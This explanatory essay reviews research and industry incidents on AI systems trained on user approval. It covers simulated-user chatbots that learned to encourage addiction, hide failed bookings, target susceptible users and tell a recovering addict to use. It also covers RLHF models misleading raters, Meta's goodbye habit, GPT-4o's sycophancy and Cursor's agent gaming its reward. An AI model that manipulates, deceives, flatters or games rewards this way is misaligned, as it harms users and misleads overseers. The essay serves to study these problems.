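Some systems are meant to influence their users. A teaching assistant should change what its pupil understands and perhaps what they enjoy, and a therapy chatbot should change how its user thinks. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that learns his preferences and keeps optimising for them may encourage those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them.

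Carroll, Foote and colleagues review several tests that philosophers have proposed for acceptable influence. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Richard Pettigrew replied that the nudge may have changed the preferences behind that judgement, and that the person should approve both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to every self that a sequence of actions could produce. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's.

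Pettigrew has also proposed giving each self a weight and maximising the weighted average of their scores. With the scores above, leaving Bob alone scores higher than keeping him converted only if the unconverted Bob gets more than about 65 percent of the weight. The method therefore requires choosing weights instead of choosing a self, and choosing new weights at each decision could make plans inconsistent.

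Real influence can run in a different direction from Bob's conversion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent, an effect that lasted at least two months. Under ParetoUD, a believer who didn't want to be persuaded could veto such a conversation, even though many people would consider it beneficial.

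Inaction is not a neutral baseline either. To measure the influence of a social media feed, researchers have compared it with a chronological feed, random recommendations, a different recommender and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait had been the default, restoring the reader's trust with ordinary news would have counted as influence. The counterfactual repair for the child choosing a career also depended on its default policy.

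A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality consists in satisfying them. On this view, even the right way of combining Bob's scores would not be enough, because the scores may leave out what matters.

### Governing how preferences form

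Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose regulating how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences. They argue that any design makes some actions easier and others harder, so a system cannot interact with people without shaping them. Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. For example, people rate a medical treatment more highly when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same.

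They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, lasting commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. This helps describe Alice's case, in which a want for a burger conflicts with a commitment to her health, but it doesn't settle the case, since people can also have good reasons to drop a commitment. Kanwal and Tran want changes in preferences to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering for the person. The converted Bob might well be coherent and endorse his new views on reflection. To rule out his conversion, someone would have to judge the evidence for the conspiracy theories or the system's methods, and his scores include no information about either.

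Tomašev and colleagues model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. A user's values are a vector $V$, the assistant's model of them is $M$, and $E$ represents the values best suited to current social conditions. At each step, the assistant updates its model by

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t.$$

The user's values move towards $M$ at a rate $\alpha$, because people absorb the outlook of an assistant they rely on, and towards $E$ at a rate $w$, because they learn from experience. (The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of friends.) If conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, these rules imply that the user's values eventually trail behind by

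$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Let $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$. Without an assistant, the lag is 0.1. With an influential assistant that updates slowly ($\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$), it is 0.5. If the assistant updates faster, with $\lambda = 0.4$, the lag is 0.15. An assistant that faithfully follows an outdated picture of its user can therefore hold that user back, much as initial reward locked in Bob's views. Users may not notice, because in this model their trust depends on how closely the assistant agrees with them, not on how well either suits current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time. But their model assumes that some set of values is best at each moment, and a normatively ambiguous problem has no such set.

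In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a generator that learns from its users' choices while its output changes their tastes. In each round, users see several samples and tend to pick the one closest to their tastes. The platform retrains the generator on the chosen samples, and the users' tastes then drift towards what the retrained generator typically produces.

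Suppose the generator produces only pictures of cats and dogs, and 55 percent are cats. Users compare two pictures at a time, and their tastes always match the latest mix. With a moderate setting for how strongly taste affects choice, the model's equations give 86 percent cats after ten rounds and 99.9 percent after twenty. If users' tastes had stayed as they were at the start, the share after ten rounds would have been only 67 percent. If the generator had started with 55 percent dogs, almost all the pictures would have ended up being of dogs, and users would have come to prefer them. High approval at the end is therefore weak evidence of whether people originally wanted cats or dogs.

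Wei and colleagues prove that mixing enough outside data into every round gives the system a single stable outcome, wherever it starts. In the example, if more than a fifth of the training data comes from a balanced set of pictures, the generator returns to an even mix. They also give a method for choosing the outside data to preserve a desired level of diversity at the lowest cost. Because users' tastes follow the generator in this model, whoever chooses that data also influences what users come to like.

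## A chatbot trained on the approval of simulated users

The picture generator example modeled its users only with equations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes actual chatbots trained on the approval of users played by other language models. Its focus is *user feedback*, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the person using a product. Developers have to pay annotators but get user feedback for free, and they can use it to tailor replies to individual customers.

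Training ran in rounds. The chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. Because a language model assigns a probability $P(k)$ to each rating $k$, the researchers could use the average

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k).$$

The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot held the next batch of conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

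The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. The same model simulated the users in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the fourth. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 128,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot was never trained on the same one twice.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
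|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to drink, gamble, steal or the like, and hopes for permission | Encouragement | To encourage the behaviour and leave out the harm |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The conversation after a pleasant experience of trying it | To play down the risks so that more users go ahead |
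| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion in the question | Strong agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicines from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock levels so nobody would notice. Outside action advice, the original model had almost never behaved harmfully, and the algorithm could discover new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under the same training.

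### What the replies can change

In therapy talk, the chatbot gives one reply and the user rates it. The user was ready to reward encouragement before the chatbot wrote anything, so the chatbot has found a weakness in its evaluator without changing the evaluator. This is gaming, like a pupil discovering that the teacher gives high marks to long essays. The same is true when the chatbot answers political questions.

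In the booking setting, the user's standard also stays fixed, since they want a ticket throughout, but the chatbot controls what they know. The user would presumably give the lie a low rating if they could see that the booking had failed, so the lie works by changing the information that reaches them.

Action advice has two turns, and the first can change the user who rates the second. Suppose a user who has gambled and enjoyed it rates the next reply 9, and a user who hasn't gambled rates it 6. If leaving out the risks raises the chance that the user gambles from 30 to 80 percent, the expected rating rises from 6.9 to 8.4. The chatbot benefits from changing the user's situation, much as the system that converted Bob benefited from his new opinions. The researchers built the pleasant experience into the simulation and acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

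Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They prefer to reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as changes in their values, though they accept that one could describe their settings mathematically as changes to the user's reward function. But hiding a failed booking tampers with the evaluator's inputs even if the user's values stay the same.

The harmful behaviour did not require a long horizon, since each conversation contained only one or two rated replies. The researchers also tried up to ten rated replies, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Shortening the horizon would not prevent the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, because the chatbot gets its reward immediately.

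### Finding the susceptible two percent

Because many people would dislike a therapist who encouraged their addiction, the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and its notes on them suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The other users rewarded sound advice, and the notes described them as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly.

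An example with invented ratings illustrates how training on approval can favor targeting susceptible users. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 7.90. One that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. Targeting raises the average only slightly, but it lowers no user's rating if the chatbot can tell the groups apart. If it is unsure, it gets the highest average by encouraging anyone who is more than 50 percent likely to be susceptible.

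Follow-up experiments, with equal numbers in each group, tested how the chatbot could tell:

- When the notes were gone and the opening messages gave only faint clues, it struggled to separate the groups after one message but had no trouble after two.
- When the opening situations were identical, it had to learn from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with others.
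- When the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target people who liked red. It did so faster than when the notes described users as gullible.

Deleting descriptions of vulnerability from a chatbot's memory would therefore not be enough to prevent targeting, because anything that correlates with susceptibility can serve as a cue. Paid annotators are harder to target, since a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it, but it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

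### Safety data and a filter

The researchers mixed standard safety data into every round, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training examples.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

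In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter missed this even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding an error was deceptive. Filtering arguably pushed the chatbot towards a deeper influence on its evaluator, because raising doubts about a trip can change what users want as well as what they believe, which was all the lie had changed.

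The filter failed differently in therapy conversations. Those it let through were mostly harmless, but a chatbot trained on them still became harmful. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently get better ratings, a model can apparently learn to be more indulgent than any example it was trained on.

### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models in two ways for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. In the first test, the models answered quiz questions, and the researchers checked whether their answers changed when the user suggested one. In the second, the models gave feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and the researchers checked whether the feedback was kinder when the user liked the work or had written it. They also tested for toxicity by having the models complete unfinished sentences.

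Test scores often changed little, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2 percent of the therapy users were susceptible, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. No user in the tests depends on the chatbot and wants permission to drink, so nothing prompts a model that has learned to respond to such people to behave differently. Safety data made the scores more misleading, because it improved them without making therapy conversations much safer.

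The harmful habits also appeared outside the situations that had produced them. For example, the model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. When the harm was obvious, as in therapy talk, checking replies to users like those in training detected it better than the standard tests did. But the AI judge often missed subtle steering, and outside evaluators usually have no access to the training conversations.

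*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests for the problem more directly. People in the US, the UK and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative methods and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. An average over all participants could still miss manipulation that affects only one person in fifty.

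When the researchers asked the trained chatbot to plan its replies in private notes, it nearly always argued that harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, a man had been off methamphetamine for three days. The chatbot wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, then told him to take a small hit. The notes are only weak evidence that it intended to manipulate him, because the researchers had used an extreme prompt to draw out this reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its reply.

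### Human raters and a disputed experiment

No real person gave any of this feedback, which is an obvious objection to the study. The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, and they made the booking tool fail every time. They reply that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. The objection is also weaker if developers themselves train on simulated users, because the simulation is then the real evaluator. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a study of models that compete for audiences, El and Zou (2025) cite growing evidence that training with simulated users is promising.

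*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with real raters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a *reward model* to predict people's ratings and then trains the chatbot to score well with it. One chatbot answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward model had learned either from judgments of similar arguments or from general preferences between chatbot replies. Another chatbot wrote programs and earned its reward when they passed the two easiest tests.

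The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more if they judged correctly. RLHF barely improved the chatbots' accuracy, but it had a large effect on the raters:

| | Answers, specialised reward model | Answers, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
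| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the first chatbot invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, and even its faulty programs often passed every test the raters devised.

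The training signal came from the reward models and the two tests, not from these raters. The models and tests stayed fixed throughout, so the chatbots could not influence them. The experiment would show that habits learned by gaming a fixed evaluator can also mislead people. The hard-to-read programs come closer to influencing the evaluator, because they make it harder for a rater to find out what is wrong.

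Even this conclusion is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the result. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could not assess whether an answer was right. The chatbot was given passages cut so short that about 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, training could teach the chatbot little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose above 70 percent and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

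Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passages deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. The critics reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests on people, so the programming result is better supported, though shortened prompts affected that too. Carroll was also a lead researcher on the simulated-user study, which had cited this experiment as evidence from real people, and that evidence now looks considerably weaker.

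### How people rate flattery

Other evidence concerns what people reward. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* later published, describes two experiments with 1,604 people. The preprint reports that 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. The other 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In each experiment, the AI sided with a randomly chosen half of the participants.

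Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 percent higher in both experiments. They were also 13 percent more inclined to use the AI again and trusted it 6 to 9 percent more. After the live conversations, people the chatbot had flattered were 25 percent more convinced they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to make amends.

The size of these differences depends on what the flattering chatbot is compared with. In the live experiment, the unflattering chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results compare flattery with condemnation, so a tactful, balanced chatbot might have scored as well as the flattering one. Condemning people also reduced the ratings surprisingly little.

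The ratings show that real people reward flattery, so a chatbot could get higher ratings by flattering them. They don't show that flattery changes how people rate later replies, because each participant gave ratings only once. It plausibly could, since someone who has become more certain of being right may rate the next reply that disagrees more harshly. Flattered users would also supply more of the future feedback if they return more often. Testing this would require following the same people over several conversations. The researchers set the chatbots' attitudes through instructions, so the experiments also don't show what training on the ratings would produce.

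Each simulated therapy user was either susceptible or not, and the chatbot could not change that. Real people's susceptibility seems less fixed. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with manipulative replies varied with the framing, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects were still present a week later. A chatbot might therefore be able to make its users more susceptible, as well as find those who already are.

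### Real votes and newer models

People's preferences between chatbot replies offer another check on the simulated feedback. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two replies, the winning reply was more validating than the loser in 28.4 percent of cases, less validating in 19.8 percent, and equally validating in the rest.

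The gap widened to 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the gap for such claims was 3.4 points. In another, designed to collect diverse values from people in five countries, it was −2.3, so the less validating reply won slightly more often. This fits the worry that users' votes are easier to exploit than annotators' judgments, although the datasets also contain different conversations. The overall preference for validation is far weaker than the one built into the simulated therapy users.

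Chatbots can also tailor their flattery to individuals without training on those individuals' feedback. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Such a profile resembles the notes the simulated therapist used to find susceptible users.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama 3.2 model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values chosen because they were likely to favour flattery, such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was only 2.95 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. The drastic changes in the simulated therapist therefore probably depended heavily on how generously its users rewarded harmful replies.

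A more direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), reused the therapy and political settings with new prompts for the chatbot and its judge. It found that safety training can make the learned behaviour more or less harmful, depending on how researchers design the environment. The weak effect of safety data in the original experiments may therefore not carry over to other products or users.

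## Live products trained on their users' reactions

The gambling pharmacist and the other users in those experiments were language models, and researchers decided in advance what they would reward. Companies also train AI systems on the reactions of real customers. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have all published accounts of doing this, and all three got behaviour they didn't want.

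### Hearts for saying goodbye

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold on a reply to give it a heart. About one reply in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training signal.

They chose hearts partly because the people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of replies a person gave a heart on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8 percent higher. For a thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher. This is only a correlation, and people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

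The researchers then trained a reward model to predict hearts so they could score replies no user had seen. They used a million replies, 10 percent of which had hearts, a higher share than in actual use. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live trials. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because users seldom give a refusal a heart.

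Finally, they trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts during training. In all three, the reward model for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the one for safety had a weight of 0.3.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
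| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The baseline got about 1,000 hearts per million replies, so the increases amount to roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts per million. The smaller increase has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one enthusiastic user may give several hearts.

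Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero. On the usual scale for such models, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56 percent of the time.

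The goodbyes came from a habit of Meta's users, who often give a heart as they leave. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The reward model picked up this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

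However, the extra goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if each one had received hearts at twice the average rate, the total would have risen by only about 2 percent. Most of the 28 percent increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. The largest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

This is a clear case of a model exploiting a fixed habit. Meta trained the chatbot against a reward model built from past reactions, so nothing the chatbot wrote during training could change how people gave hearts. That would change if Meta trained its next reward model on hearts given to this chatbot, or kept whichever version got the most hearts in a live trial.

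Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still allow a goodbye to someone who is leaving. They also want to train on longer-term signals such as retention and trust. That would weaken the chatbot's incentive to say goodbye, but it would give it a stronger incentive to change its users.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost immediately that it flattered them. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

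In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

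Users' ratings can be a useful training signal and still favor flattery if they are given too much weight. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 4 and 9. If the ratings have 10% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the frank reply scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If the ratings have 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a live trial, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Its trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Since the new training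 signal came from the same kind of ratings, the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval by flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The update, known internally as HH, stood out in the trial partly because people were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Training on hearts had instead pushed Meta's chatbot towards ending conversations. Training on approval can apparently produce opposite habits, depending on when people tend to give it and what else the company selects for.

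OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, which the company kept because it was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. The March version was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. The signal added in April therefore can't fully explain ChatGPT's flattery.

GPT-4o earned its ratings by exploiting users' existing taste for agreeable replies. It is less clear whether it also changed its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three people who died. These cases suggest that the chatbot can affect some people profoundly, but they don't show that training rewarded it for doing so, because a thumbs-up for one reply doesn't reward the model for what the user does later.

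Choosing between versions by how often people return can give that credit, much as population-based training did in the simulated news recommender. There is no evidence that HH won its trial by making people dependent. Users may simply have enjoyed it.

### What OpenAI has said since

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The company still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a product that is useful.

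GPT-5 came out the same month. OpenAI graded replies for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a test where lower is better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early live trials, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

This kind of grade removes the reward for pleasing the user if the grader ignores whether the user liked the reply. The model may still learn to game the grader, and if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, the test scores could partly reflect that gaming. Users' reactions still influence another part of GPT-5, the router that decides which model answers each question. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include which replies people prefer and when they switch models.

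In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. But some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

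OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers who missed it. When it later announced the model's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These people may always have wanted a warm chatbot, or months of using GPT-4o may have made them want one. OpenAI would have received the same requests either way. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, also describes the company's growing emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

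Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also blame short-term approval for flattery. They want AI companies to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using delayed outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. They acknowledge that such outcomes are rare and noisy, which makes it hard to tell which replies caused them. Another problem is that an assistant could reduce people's regret by changing what they regret, as in the example of Alice and her burgers.

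### How much flattery comes from preference data

OpenAI described user feedback as one likely cause of the flattery. Two papers from 2026 differ on how important preference data is in general.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the common form of training that maximises a learned reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

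$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $x$ is the user's message, $y$ is a reply, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards it. Each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the original model agrees with it 30 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user, and $\beta$ is 1. The weight on agreement becomes $0.3 \times e \approx 0.82$, compared with 0.7 for correction, so the trained model agrees 54 percent of the time. Training amplifies the original model's existing tendency to agree, so if that model had agreed only 1 percent of the time, the trained one would agree 2.7 percent of the time.

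Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies receive more reward on average than corrections. This gap can arise when the people who compare replies favour agreement. In their experiments, such gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the example, a penalty of 1 brings agreement back to 30 percent, but no lower.

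Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most of the problem is already there before preference training begins. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The first stage is pretraining on large amounts of text. In the second, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. Only then does it train on preferences between replies. Averaging their results over the three models gives these sycophancy rates:

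| Test | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates or spares the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after fine-tuning came after preference training, when OLMo 3 trained on tasks with checkable answers, where rewards don't depend on anyone's approval. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during that stage.

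The two papers are compatible. Shapira and colleagues explain when one stage of training makes sycophancy worse, and Yang and colleagues measure how much each stage contributes in three fairly small models. If Yang and colleagues' results hold more widely, a penalty that only stops preference training from adding flattery would leave most of the flattery in place. They conclude that the example answers developers choose may matter more than users' preferences.

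The thumbs-up button could still have contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy, though, because the three models learned from fixed public datasets, whereas ChatGPT's ratings came from the people it was flattering. The newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy is more likely when the person who writes the prompt also judges the reply. Consistent with this, Chatbot Arena's public voters preferred validation more strongly than crowdworkers did.

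Fine-tuning data can also pass on habits that a reward created earlier. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, using a reward that happened to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.

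Goblins then began appearing in responses without that personality. OpenAI found many of them in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and notes that reusing a model's own outputs this way can reinforce a habit. Someone who tested GPT-5.5 only before and after fine-tuning might blame the example answers, even though a reward had started the habit. Flattery could spread the same way if developers take example answers from chatbots that have already learned to please people.

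### A coding agent that avoided its marks

Cursor's agent, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on people's ordinary work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from conversations with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, checks the new version on a set of tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data nearly always come from the version that Cursor is training.

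In a live trial of Composer 1.5, this training made the agent's edits 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and the first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are only limited evidence that the software itself got better.

Composer also found two ways to avoid penalties. One involved *tool calls*, the formatted requests it sends to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to send one when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it escape the penalty for failing.

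The effect doesn't require planning. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a type of task one time in five. A proper attempt then earns −0.6 on average. Examples with broken calls are discarded and cause no update, so training never directly rewards those calls. But failed attempts make proper attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all the agent's options must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely.

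Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a proper attempt at −0.6 is again the better choice.

The second problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Asking is often right, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the agent edited. Without a fix, its editing rate would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

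Letting a model opt out of being judged can work well if its designers set the terms. Cursor's earlier Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. In the simplified version of its reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

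$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, people accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

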